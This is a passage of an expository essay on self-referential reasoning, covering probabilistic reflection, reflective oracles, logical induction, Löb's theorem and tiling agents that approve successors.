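Leitgeb's theory is consistent if probabilities need only add up for finitely many alternatives. McGee's series shows why requiring them to add up for infinitely many would cause trouble. For each item in the series, there are only finitely many finite rounds in which the reasoner does not accept it, so the probability that it does not accept that item is 0. Yet M₀, the statement that there is some item it does not accept, has probability 1. Adding up the infinitely many zeros would require M₀ to have probability 0 instead.

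Frequencies also don't always approach a value. Suppose an item changes its verdict only in rounds 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Each unbroken run of verdicts is then twice as long as everything before it, so the frequency of acceptance keeps rising to at least ⅔ and falling back to ⅓ or less. Statements such as E raise a different problem, because the reasoner rejects E in every finite round and accepts it forever afterwards. Campbell-Moore and colleagues therefore calculate frequencies in finite samples of stages from the whole sequence, including those past ω. They use an ultrafilter, a set-theoretic device that specifies which collections of samples count as "enough", to turn these frequencies into one probability.

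Many ultrafilters would work, and the probabilities depend on which one is chosen. The authors consider several conditions to narrow the choice. One makes every stage count, and another lets the calculation ignore early stages, when the reasoner may still reject obvious truths. These two conditions conflict if applied without restriction. Under Herzberger's rule, however, the sequence eventually enters a loop. The authors find it most attractive philosophically to discard the stages before the loop and weight each stage in the loop's first pass equally.

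Campbell-Moore and colleagues stress that these probabilities are not degrees of belief. A probability of ½ for a coin toss expresses uncertainty about a fact, and looking at the coin removes that uncertainty. A reasoner that knows the entire pattern of item 60 has nothing left to find out, but the probability is still ½. They suggest that the two may still be connected, so that a reasoner that knows an item's probability in this sense should believe the item to the same degree.

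### Revision without new evidence

Throughout a revision sequence, the photographs and all other facts stay the same, so a reasoner that changes its verdict on item 60 is responding only to its own previous verdict. It hasn't learned anything new about the item, as a doctor learns about a patient from a blood test before changing a diagnosis. The sequence therefore can't by itself describe how an agent should respond to new evidence.

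Löwe shows how the method might still help. Suppose an agent believes "p" and "If p, then q", and then learns that q is false. Holding the new fact fixed and revising everything else gives two stable outcomes. In one the agent keeps "p" and gives up "If p, then q", and in the other it does the reverse. The method identifies these options but doesn't determine which one the agent should adopt.

In *Pointer Semantics with Forward Propagation*, Ghosh, Löwe and Saraf trace the difficulty to the ordinary rule, which uses facts to judge the statements that depend on them but never uses those statements to judge the facts. They add a step in the other direction and a third value for "unknown", then test the result on an example in which Professor Smith asks by email about two meetings. Jones replies that the faculty meets at 10 and the library committee at 11, and that Miller is always wrong. Miller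 replies that the faculty meeting is cancelled and that Jones is always wrong. The secretary gives the same times as Jones but adds that everything Miller says is correct. Smith starts by trusting the secretary, with everything else unknown. The process settles after one round, and Smith believes the library committee will meet but is undecided about the faculty meeting.

That seems sensible, but Smith still accepts the secretary's whole message, which contradicts itself about the faculty meeting. The authors acknowledge that their approach is much less developed than established theories of belief change.

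The test for stability is easier to transfer. A reasoner unsure about one of its verdicts can assume the opposite and work through the consequences again with the same evidence. If it returns to the original verdict, the evidence supports that verdict regardless of the starting assumption. If it stays with the opposite, as with item 73, its confidence came from the starting assumption. If, without settling, it returns to a complete set of verdicts it has already tried, reconsidering by the same rule will only repeat the cycle. It then needs new evidence or a different rule. If it has to act before it finds either, the verdict it acts on depends on the round in which it stopped.

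## The view that a reasoner should hold degrees of belief about its own beliefs

A reasoner that must accept or reject item 60 can't settle on a verdict, because each verdict makes the other one correct. If it can instead assign the item any probability from 0 to 1, there may be an intermediate value that it has no reason to change. These probabilities are degrees of belief, unlike the frequencies that the revision theory can assign to an item. Some of them are about the reasoner's own degrees of belief.

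### The 30% sentence

Let W be the sentence "The reasoner assigns W a probability below 30%". This is π, the sentence that made exact introspection contradictory, with 30% in place of ½. W also leads to a contradiction if the reasoner is certain of every true statement about its own probabilities. If it assigns W less than 30%, W is true, so it must assign W 100%. If it assigns W 30% or more, W is false, so it must assign W 0%.

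Both cases are contradictory, so a continuous range of values isn't enough by itself. This can be seen on a graph whose horizontal axis gives a possible probability for W and whose vertical axis gives the probability that a reasoner who knew the first number exactly would have to assign. The line runs along the top of the graph until 30% and then drops to the bottom. A stable value would be a point where the line meets the diagonal, on which the two numbers are equal, but this line jumps across the diagonal without touching it. A continuous line would have to meet the diagonal somewhere, because it would start on or above it at the left and end on or below it at the right. The reasoner therefore needs something to fill the jump at 30%, and slight uncertainty about itself is enough.

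Suppose the reasoner knows its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. If it assigns W 29%, it is still certain that its probability is below 30%, and the first contradiction returns. If it assigns 31%, the second one returns. But if it assigns exactly 30%, it is certain that its probability lies between 29.999% and 30.001%, or within any narrower margin of 30%, but not whether it is below 30%. It can give the claim that the probability is below 30% a probability of 30%, the same as it gives W. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post that uses nearly the same sentence, describes such a reasoner as about 30% confident that the probability is slightly under 30% and 70% confident that it is slightly over.

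### The reflection principle

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász made this idea general in 2013. Write P(φ) for the probability that the reasoner actually assigns to a sentence φ, and P(⌜φ⌝) for the expression in the reasoner's own language that refers to that number. The probabilities must be coherent, meaning that they obey the usual laws: tautologies have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(φ) is the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). The principle of probabilistic reflection then requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

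a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

Whenever the reasoner's probability for a sentence φ lies strictly between two fractions, the reasoner is certain that it does. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the 2013 paper, explains why this implication runs only one way. Let G be the sentence "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". If the implication ran both ways, P(G) would be below 1 exactly when the reasoner was certain that it was. But that certainty is certainty of G itself, so P(G) would be below 1 exactly when it equalled 1, which is a contradiction.

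The one-way principle still limits the reasoner's errors about itself. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to "My probability for φ is at least a and at most b", then P(φ) lies in that range. Otherwise P(φ) would lie outside the range by some margin, and the reasoner would be certain of that and give the statement probability zero.

This view is attractive mainly because it leaves fewer questions unanswered than Kripke's theory does. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the result, objects that a theory with undefined sentences sets no limit on how many there are. Many properties that matter to a self-referential reasoner are undefined, along with the contrived examples. A reasoner with probabilities assigns a number to all of them. The paper also argues that the reasoner loses little by having some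 numbers between 0 and 1, since most meaningful claims need such numbers anyway.

### The proof from Kakutani's theorem

The existence proof handles jumps like the one at 30% by allowing a whole set of values there. It uses a rule that maps each possible probability for W to the probabilities that W may then have. Below 30% the only permitted output is 1, and above 30% it is 0. At exactly 30%, the reasoner can't tell which side it is on, so every output from 0 to 1 is permitted. This makes 30% the only value that is among its own outputs.

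Kakutani's theorem gives conditions under which a rule of this kind must have a fixed point, an input that is one of its own outputs. The inputs must form a non-empty set that is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and compact (roughly, closed and bounded). Each input's set of outputs must be non-empty and convex. The rule must also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of inputs and a sequence of matching outputs both approach limits, the output limit is a permitted output for the input limit.

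The proof applies an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem to all the reasoner's probabilities at once. Let T be any consistent theory that the reasoner starts with, such as arithmetic.

1. The inputs are all the coherent ways of assigning probabilities that give every sentence of T probability 1. There is at least one, because T is consistent, and averaging two of them gives another.
2. For each assignment P, list every true statement of the form "P(⌜φ⌝) lies strictly between a and b". The outputs for P are the assignments that are certain of everything on the list. They are the assignments that describe P correctly.
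3. P always has an output, because the reasoner's symbol for its own probabilities could simply refer to P. An average of two outputs is also an output, since both are certain of the whole list.
4. The graph is closed. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do the probabilities of all assignments close enough to P. Their outputs are certain of it, and so is the limit of those outputs.
5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P is one of its own outputs. It describes itself correctly, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

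Step 4 would fail for exact statements. The assignments approaching 30% from below are all below 30%, but their limit is not.

### What such a reasoner cannot compute, state or believe

The proof gives no method for finding P, and if T includes arithmetic, no program can compute P to any desired precision. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explains why. Such a program could compute each sentence's probability precisely enough to rule out either 0 or 1. This would sort all sentences into two groups, with every provable sentence in one and every refutable sentence in the other, which no program can do.

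The same post constructs a reflective P that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each probability that approaches the right number, though the program never establishes how close any guess is. The post defines P by a formula in the reasoner's existing language, so the reasoner's beliefs are about the procedure that generates them. The procedure first searches for a proof that it will not behave in some particular way, and if it finds one, it behaves in that way. A consistent theory therefore can't contain such a proof, so the reasoner can believe the truth about its own probabilities but can't prove much about them. Because a limit-computable P can be defined in arithmetic, a theorem in the work of Mercier and colleagues implies that it can't give every truth of arithmetic probability 1.

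The reasoner can also be wrong about exact statements of its own probabilities. The principle forces P(G) to equal 1, because any lower value would make the reasoner certain of G. Since G claims that P(G) is below 1, the reasoner is certain of something false about itself, although the error is smaller than any margin it could name. W is false as well, since 30% is not below 30%. An outside observer who knows the reasoner's probabilities can see that W is false, but the reasoner still gives it a probability of 30%. In the discussion below *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one of the paper's authors calls the limitation modest and compares it to programming, where nobody relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

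The reasoner also can't be certain of the reflection principle itself, which is more troubling. If it satisfies the principle, it can't be certain of both the principle and its own coherence.

1. The reasoner can argue: "If my probability for G is below 1, I am certain that it is. That is G, so my probability for G is 1." It concludes that its probability for G is not below 1.
2. It is therefore certain that G is false, and P(G) = 0.
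3. Because it satisfies the principle, it is certain that its probability for G is below 1. It is therefore certain of G, which contradicts line 2.

A coherent reasoner can be certain of the principle if it doesn't satisfy it. It could stop at line 2, giving G probability 0 while being certain that it gives G probability 1. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens the result by showing that a reasoner that satisfies the principle must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and reflective. The post came out of an attempt to let a reasoner start with a small confidence in its own reflectiveness and increase it by conditioning, the standard way of updating a probability on new information. The plan fails because conditioning can't raise a probability of 0.

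A weaker principle requires only that the reasoner's expected value for one of its own estimates equal that estimate, so overestimates and underestimates may cancel out. Some probability assignments provably satisfy this principle and also give probability 1 to the statement that they satisfy it.

Satisfying the 2013 principle doesn't guarantee sensible decisions either. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described an agent that chooses between a sure payoff of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 unless V is true, where V is "The agent assigns V a probability below 10%". The agent assigns V 10%, so the gamble is worth 9 on average. But the agent may be certain that it will take the sure 5 and believe that V would probably be true if it gambled. It then values the gamble at less than 5 and takes the sure payoff, as it expected. The principle permits this because it doesn't constrain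 the agent's beliefs about what would be true if it did something it is certain it won't do.

### Axioms for a probability that applies to itself

A notion of probability is type-free if it applies to sentences that mention that same notion. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) sets out a minimal theory of type-free degrees of belief. The theory contains the ordinary laws of probability for finitely many alternatives, and a rule that whenever it proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has probability 1. The paradox of the knower also needs the principle that whatever the reasoner knows is true. The theory omits the corresponding principle, that whatever has probability 1 is true, because a reasoner can be certain of something and still be wrong.

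The minimal theory is consistent, but a modest principle of introspection makes it inconsistent. The principle is that if a reasoner is certain of a sentence, it is certain that it is certain of it:

Pr(φ) = 1 → Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ that the theory proves equivalent to "Pr(λ) is not 1".

1. Suppose that Pr(λ) = 1. By introspection, the reasoner is certain that Pr(λ) = 1.
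2. It is also certain of the equivalence, because the theory proves it. So it is certain that λ is false, and Pr(λ) = 0. This contradicts line 1.
3. The theory has therefore proved that Pr(λ) is not 1, which is equivalent to λ. So it proves λ.
4. By the rule, it also proves that Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts line 3.

The principle is much weaker than exact self-knowledge, since it concerns only what the reasoner is certain of. However, line 4 applies the rule to a sentence derived from the principle, which is legitimate only if the principle is itself an axiom. As Cieśliński and colleagues point out, the proof doesn't rule out a reasoner whose probabilities happen to satisfy the principle. The same distinction between satisfying a requirement and being certain that one satisfies it applies to the 2013 principle.

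The theory can't accommodate the principle that if a reasoner isn't certain of φ, then it is certain that it isn't certain of φ. Nor can it accommodate the converse, that if the reasoner is certain that it isn't certain of φ, then it isn't certain of φ. It can accommodate the principle that if the reasoner is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ. For each sentence the theory proves, it also proves that the sentence has probability 1, but no consistent extension of the theory proves the general statement that everything it proves has probability 1.

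More surprisingly, the theory also conflicts with a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought uncontroversial. The principle is that the probability of φ, on the supposition that one's present probability for φ is a, should be a. If φ is λ and a is 1, then λ should be certain on the supposition that Pr(λ) = 1, but λ is false on that supposition. The reasoner can avoid the contradiction only by giving the supposition probability 0. Since the supposition is equivalent to the negation of λ, λ then has probability 1. The theory therefore proves that Pr(λ) = 1, so by the rule the reasoner is certain of the supposition to which it gave probability 0.

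Cieśliński and colleagues also examine a stronger theory, in which probabilities must add up for infinitely many alternatives. McGee's argument shows that this theory is ω-inconsistent, which they consider almost as bad as a plain contradiction. They recommend the weaker theory as a background for testing other principles, because it has a model with only the ordinary numbers and proves no new mathematics.

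### Whether incoherence can be rational

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that sentences of this kind can make it rational to break the laws of probability. Campbell-Moore (2016) discusses the argument at length in *Self-Referential Probability* and rejects it. In her everyday example, Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence, and she is too bad an actor to fake that. She will therefore be promoted if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below ½.

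Andy Egan and Adam Elga hold that rational people never accept that their own opinions on a matter are reliably wrong. On their view, a rational Alice would never believe this about herself. That reply doesn't work for π, the sentence "The probability of π is less than ½", because arithmetic proves that π is equivalent to its content, and anyone who is certain of arithmetic has to accept the equivalence.

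Caie's argument starts from a standard defence of coherence based on how far a reasoner's probabilities are from the truth. One common measure of this, the Brier score, counts a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0, squares the distance between each probability and that value, and takes the average. Suppose that a reasoner gives 0.6 both to "The animal in photograph 17 is a cat" and to its negation. Whatever the animal is, the reasoner's score is 0.26, but it would be 0.25 if the reasoner gave 0.5 to each, so the incoherent probabilities are needlessly inaccurate. For a wide range of measures, for every incoherent assignment there is a coherent one that is more accurate whatever the truth is.

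The comparison assumes that the reasoner's probabilities don't affect which sentences are true, but they do affect whether π is true. Caie therefore scores each assignment only in the situation that would hold if the reasoner adopted it.

| Probability of π | Probability of "not π" | Is π true? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | no | ¼ |
| ½ | 1 | no | ⅛ |

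The last row has the lowest possible score, and its probabilities add up to 1½. The reasoner makes π false by raising its probability for π to ½, so it can be fully confident of "not π". No coherent assignment scores below ¼.

Campbell-Moore objects that the same criterion has much stranger consequences. If a sentence is true exactly when its probability lies between −¼ and ½, its most accurate probability is −¼, unless some separate argument rules out negative numbers. If the reasoner considers π together with a trivially equivalent sentence, by this criterion it should give ½ to π and 0 to the other. The result can also depend on how accuracy is measured. She constructs a sentence for which the most accurate probabilities for the sentence and its negation are 0.6 and 0.2 under the Brier score, but 0.5 and 0 under a measure that uses absolute differences instead of squared ones.

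Caie's second argument against coherence is that it conflicts with introspection, but Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's accuracy criterion does too. For the sentence "The probability of this sentence is at most ½", the most accurate probability is exactly ½, which makes the sentence true. The reasoner is then only half confident of a true statement about its own probability.

She also disputes the reason for adopting the criterion. Following Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, she separates the accuracy of a state of belief from the benefits of the act of adopting it. Beliefs should fit the world, and a reasoner that chooses a probability to make its other beliefs true is making the world fit them. On her preferred approach, the reasoner uses its current probabilities to work out what is true and judges every alternative against that.

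This leaves an introspective reasoner with no stable probability for π. Suppose it currently gives π a probability of ⅓. Then π is true, so the most accurate probability is 1. If the reasoner moves to 1, π becomes false and the most accurate probability is 0, which makes π true again. Campbell-Moore identifies these steps with a revision sequence. She finds stable states only if the reasoner may have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The 2013 principle allows another stable state, in which the reasoner gives probability ½ to both π and its negation. The reasoner still obeys the laws of probability, but it doesn't know exactly which side of ½ its probability for π is on.

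Betting raises a similar problem. The "Dutch book" argument for coherence is that a reasoner with incoherent probabilities will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. But a reasoner that bets on π at its own odds can be made to lose no matter what probability x it gives π. If x is at least ½, π is false, and the reasoner loses by paying x for a bet that pays 1 if π is true. If x is below ½, π is true, and it loses by selling that bet for x. Since even coherent reasoners lose, the guaranteed loss isn't evidence of incoherence. Campbell-Moore concludes that a reasoner shouldn't bet according to its degrees of belief in such cases.

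### Reflective oracles

In these examples, the reasoner is uncertain about a number that is already fixed. A prediction about a program can also be uncertain because the program behaves randomly. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use randomness to predict programs that have access to the predictions. Their oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query, and the programs may also toss coins. Each query has the form "Is the chance that this program outputs 'accept' greater than p?", where p is a number. For a program that always stops, the oracle must answer yes if the chance is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. A fixed-point argument like the one from Kakutani's theorem shows that such oracles exist.

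No ordinary predictor can correctly predict the program C, because C outputs the opposite of any prediction about it. Now suppose C queries the oracle about itself with p = ½, then outputs "reject" if the answer is yes and "accept" if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, C outputs "accept" with probability 1 − q.

1. If 1 − q is greater than ½, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q = 1 and C never outputs "accept", which is a contradiction.
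2. If 1 − q is less than ½, the oracle must always answer no. Then q = 0 and C always outputs "accept", which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − q = ½, and the oracle answers by the equivalent of a fair coin toss.

If C used 30% in its query, then by the same reasoning C would output "accept" 30% of the time, and the oracle would answer yes 70% of the time. This solution is the same as the one for W, except that it involves chance instead of uncertainty.

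On every run, C still does the opposite of what the oracle's answer suggests. The oracle is not mistaken, because its answer is about C's chance of accepting, not about what C will do on that run. A reasoner could likewise toss a coin to decide which tray to put item 60 in, and correctly predict a 50% chance of rejection, but its verdict would still be wrong however the coin landed.

These oracles were originally meant to give game theory a foundation in which players are ordinary parts of the environment. Game theory usually starts from a list of the players, but an embedded agent finds other agents in the world alongside objects such as rocks and clouds. Two agents that are ordinary programs can run into the same difficulty as C and its predictor when each tries to work out what the other will do. With a reflective oracle, each can treat the whole environment, including the other agent,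 as one program with random elements, and choose the action with the best expected result.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the idea to players who learn. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who notices that an opponent usually chooses rock will choose paper. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such players eventually play close to an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy, if each player's hypotheses include the others' actual strategies. That condition is hard to meet when every strategy depends on predictions of all the others, but the 2025 paper uses reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that meets it. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded predictors need a similar condition, that the real universe be among their hypotheses.

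Some but not all reflective oracles are limit-computable, so it is at least distantly plausible that real agents could approximate them. The more serious weakness is that all the players must use the same oracle. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this assumption is critical and hard to justify. Two agents that developed separately would have no obvious reason to share an oracle.

### Beliefs as market prices

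*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an ordinary program that learns to estimate its own probabilities accurately, although only in the long run. The program assigns a probability to every sentence of a language such as that of arithmetic and refines these probabilities day by day. The sentences include unsolved conjectures, claims about the output of programs that take too long to run, and claims about the program's own probabilities.

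The reasoner's beliefs work like prices in a market, an analogy that *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also uses. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If a share costs 30 cents today, the reasoner currently gives the sentence a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slower process keeps adding to a list of proved theorems. The traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell, and their running time may grow at most polynomially with the day number.

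A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. These are calculated by valuing its shares under every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far leave open. The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market. Suppose that the prices of a sentence and its negation always add up to 80 cents. A trader could buy one share of each every day and collect $1 for each pair once the sentence was settled, for a riskless profit of 20 cents a day. The criterion forbids this, so the sum of the two prices must approach $1. Other laws of probability also hold in the limit for similar reasons.

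To meet the criterion, the program simulates more and more traders and combines their orders. Each day it looks for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if each trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader may buy more and more as the price falls below 30 cents, but it can't switch suddenly from selling to buying at 30.

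Many properties follow from the criterion, and logical inductors even come to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. The self-knowledge theorem is a version of probabilistic reflection that holds in the limit. Choose a sentence φₙ for each day n, two bounds aₙ and bₙ, and a margin δₙ that shrinks towards 0, all by an efficient method. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking towards 0, such that on every day n:

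- If the price of φₙ lies between aₙ and bₙ by more than the margin δₙ, the reasoner gives the sentence "Today's price of φₙ is between aₙ and bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ.
- If the price lies outside those bounds by more than the margin, the reasoner gives that sentence a probability below εₙ.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon the errors become small, so it guarantees nothing about the reasoner's self-knowledge on any particular day. It also guarantees nothing about a price within the margin of a bound.

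Sentences like W use that exception. Let Xₙ be "The price of Xₙ on day n is below 30 cents". If the price that day is 25 cents, Xₙ is true, and a trader who buys a share will make 75 cents. If the price is 35 cents, Xₙ is false, and a trader who sells a share will keep the 35 cents. If the price missed 30 cents by at least some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader could repeat these trades and make unlimited profits. So the price of Xₙ approaches 30 cents as n grows, and for any other threshold p between 0 and 1 it approaches p. Traders lose their advantage near the threshold because their orders must vary continuously with the price, so a trader who buys below 30 cents and sells above it can trade hardly anything at prices very close to 30.

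Later, the reasoner can work out what the price was on day n and learn whether Xₙ was true. Its probability for that sentence then goes to 0 or 1. But each day there is a new sentence of the same kind, about a price the reasoner is still setting.

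## Whether a reasoner can trust its own conclusions in general

A logical inductor learns what its own probabilities are, but a reasoner can know exactly what it believes and still doubt whether those beliefs are correct. Self-trust is a reasoner's general belief that its present and future conclusions are correct. The simplest case is a reasoner that accepts only what it can prove. It might expect to be able to prove "If I can prove that photograph 17 shows a whale, then it shows a whale", and every other statement of this form. In 1955 Martin Löb published a theorem implying that a reasoner that can prove all these statements can also prove that photograph 17 shows a whale.

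### Löb's theorem

Let S be the reasoner's proof system, which includes elementary arithmetic, and write □A for the sentence "S proves A". The box here abbreviates a predicate of code numbers, so the diagonal lemma applies to it. Löb's theorem states:

If S proves □A → A, then S proves A.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma and three conditions on provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb adapted the conditions from more complicated ones that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced in 1939.

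- If S proves A, then S proves □A.
- S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- S proves □A → □□A.

These conditions hold because checking a proof is mechanical. S can confirm any proof it has, combine two proofs into a third, and prove that it can do both.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L such that S proves L ↔ (□L → A).
2. By the first condition, S proves □(L → (□L → A)).
3. Applying the second condition twice, S proves □L → (□□L → □A).
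4. By the third condition, S proves □L → □□L. With line 3, this gives □L → □A.
5. Now suppose that S also proves □A → A. With line 4, this gives □L → A.
6. By line 1, □L → A is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
7. By the first condition, S proves □L.
8. Lines 5 and 7 give A.

L is a relative of the sentence C in Curry's paradox, with "S proves" in place of "is true".

A consistent reasoner can prove "If I prove it, it is true" only about statements that it already proves. Suppose the reasoner's proof system, S, is consistent. Then S does not prove that 2 + 2 = 5, so the statement "If S proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true. An outside observer who knows that S is consistent can assert this statement, but S cannot prove it. The reasoner can still accept a statement once it has proved it, but it cannot approve in advance all the proofs it has not yet seen.

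Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which A is a contradiction, written ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ then means that S is consistent, i.e. that it does not prove a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if S proves this statement, it also proves ⊥. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "S proves H". H resembles item 73, "The reasoner accepts item 73", but the answer for H is determined. S proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem S proves H, which makes H true.

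### Belief without proof

People and programs believe many things that they cannot prove, so they might hope to escape Löb's theorem. Thomason showed in 1980 that ideal belief runs into a similar obstacle. Suppose that a reasoner meets these conditions:

- It believes elementary arithmetic and all the logical consequences of its beliefs.
- Whenever it believes something, it believes that it does.
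- For every sentence A, it believes "If I believe A, then A is true".

Such a reasoner believes every sentence whatsoever.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that the reasoner believes to be equivalent to "I do not believe G".
2. The reasoner trusts itself about G, so it believes "If I believe G, then G is true".
3. By lines 1 and 2, it believes that if it believes G, then it does not. It concludes that it does not believe G.
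4. That conclusion is equivalent to G, so it believes G.
5. By the second condition, it believes that it believes G. This contradicts its conclusion in line 3, and every sentence follows from the two together.

In Thomason's argument, the problem comes from the reasoner's confidence that its beliefs are true. Unlike the paradox of the knower, the argument does not require any of those beliefs to be true.

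The argument treats the reasoner's beliefs as a fixed set, but *Languages with Self-Reference II* emphasises that an agent's beliefs may change over time. A step-by-step reasoner might reach line 3 at noon, when it does not yet believe G, and line 4 a minute later. If it records its earlier conclusion as "I did not believe G at noon", it avoids the contradiction. But self-trust normally extends to future conclusions, and a sentence equivalent to "I will never believe this sentence" brings the problem back.

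Thomason treats belief as a predicate of sentences. Most logics of knowledge and belief instead use operators, to which the diagonal lemma does not apply. Bolander explains in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* that AI researchers found predicates attractive because they let an agent express stronger beliefs about itself than operators do.

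### Are the standard logics of knowledge and belief in trouble?

Ahrenbach (2024) argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the standard operator logics also fail once their languages contain self-referential sentences. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, whatever the reasoner knows is true, and if it does not know something, it knows that it does not. These principles imply that if it knows something, it knows that it does, which is Löb's third condition with "knows" in place of "proves". S5 also meets the other two conditions, so adding a sentence like L makes Löb's proof work for knowledge. The reasoner knows "If I know A, then A is true" for every A, because this is an axiom, and by Löb's proof it therefore knows every A.

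KD45, the usual logic of belief, assumes that the reasoner never believes a contradiction and is aware of what it does and does not believe, but not that its beliefs are true. The reasoner also believes every theorem of the logic, including "I do not believe a contradiction". With L in the language, Löb's theorem then implies that it does believe a contradiction, much as a system that proved its own consistency would be inconsistent.

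Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics. Both keep the principles that knowledge is true, that knowledge implies belief and that beliefs are consistent. Neither assumes that the reasoner is always aware of what it knows or believes. The stronger logic adds that if the reasoner believes A, it does not believe that it fails to know A. The weaker one adds that if the reasoner believes A, it does not know that it fails to know A. Ahrenbach rejects the even stronger principle that a reasoner which believes A also believes that it knows A, because that would restore Löb's third condition for belief.

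The standard logics, S5 and KD45, are consistent as usually stated, because all their axioms hold when only one situation is possible for a reasoner and it knows and believes exactly what is true there. The problem arises only when someone adds L. If A is false in that one situation, L would have to be true exactly when L is false. Ahrenbach's result therefore depends on an extra assumption about language, which a defender of these logics can reject.

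Ahrenbach anticipates this reply and makes two points against it. One is that people understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", so a logic of human knowledge should be able to express them. That is a fair complaint about how much the logics can express, but it does not make them unsound. The other is that many researchers already add self-referential sentences in order to define common knowledge. A statement A is common knowledge in a group if A is true and everyone in the group knows that A is common knowledge. Writing C for "A is common knowledge", this gives

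C ↔ (A and everyone knows C).

This formula is circular in a different way from L. Making C true can help to make the right-hand side true but can never make it false. In L ↔ (□L → A), L appears in the "if" part, so making it true can make the right-hand side false. The rule for C is monotonic, like Kripke's rules for accumulating verdicts, so it always has a fixed point. In the model with one situation, C can have the same truth value as A. Adding common knowledge to S5 therefore does not add L, and no contradiction follows.

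The replacements also fail Ahrenbach's own test. Both keep the principle that knowledge is true and the rule that the reasoner knows every theorem. If their language contains a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", Montague's 1963 argument derives a contradiction from these two, without using introspection. Dropping introspection helps more with belief, because the remaining belief principles, taken alone, are among those of the theory FS, which is consistent.

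Another option is to keep Löb's theorem and give up the principle that whatever the reasoner knows is true. Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners modest, because they are confident in particular beliefs that they can prove but not in their beliefs in general. Ahrenbach points out that Löb's theorem can help modest agents cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let A be "Both programs cooperate". If there is a proof of A, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both do. This reasoning can be formalized in the programs' proof system, so the system proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, it also proves A, so both programs cooperate.

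### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what Löb's theorem means for an agent that can rewrite itself. Their agent takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same S. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, describes a "tiling" agent as one that approves building agents very similar to itself, so that its design repeats from one generation to the next.

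The obstacle appears when the agent tries to approve the successor.

1. The agent knows that its successor will take an action b only if S proves that b is safe.
2. It wants to prove that b will be safe, whichever action b turns out to be.
3. It therefore needs the principle "If S proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for actions whose proofs it has not seen.
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this principle only for actions that it already proves to be safe.

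A successor whose every action the agent can foresee is hardly more capable than the agent itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the agent to trust its successor without predicting everything the successor will do. They call this requirement the Vingean principle.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let S+1 be S together with every statement of the form "If S proves A, then A", and let S+100 be the result of repeating this step 100 times. An agent that uses S+1 can approve a successor that uses S, but not one that uses S+1. A line of agents that starts with S+100 can therefore build 100 successors, each able to prove less than its parent, and the last cannot approve another. Starting with a system indexed by an infinite ordinal does not let the line continue forever, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

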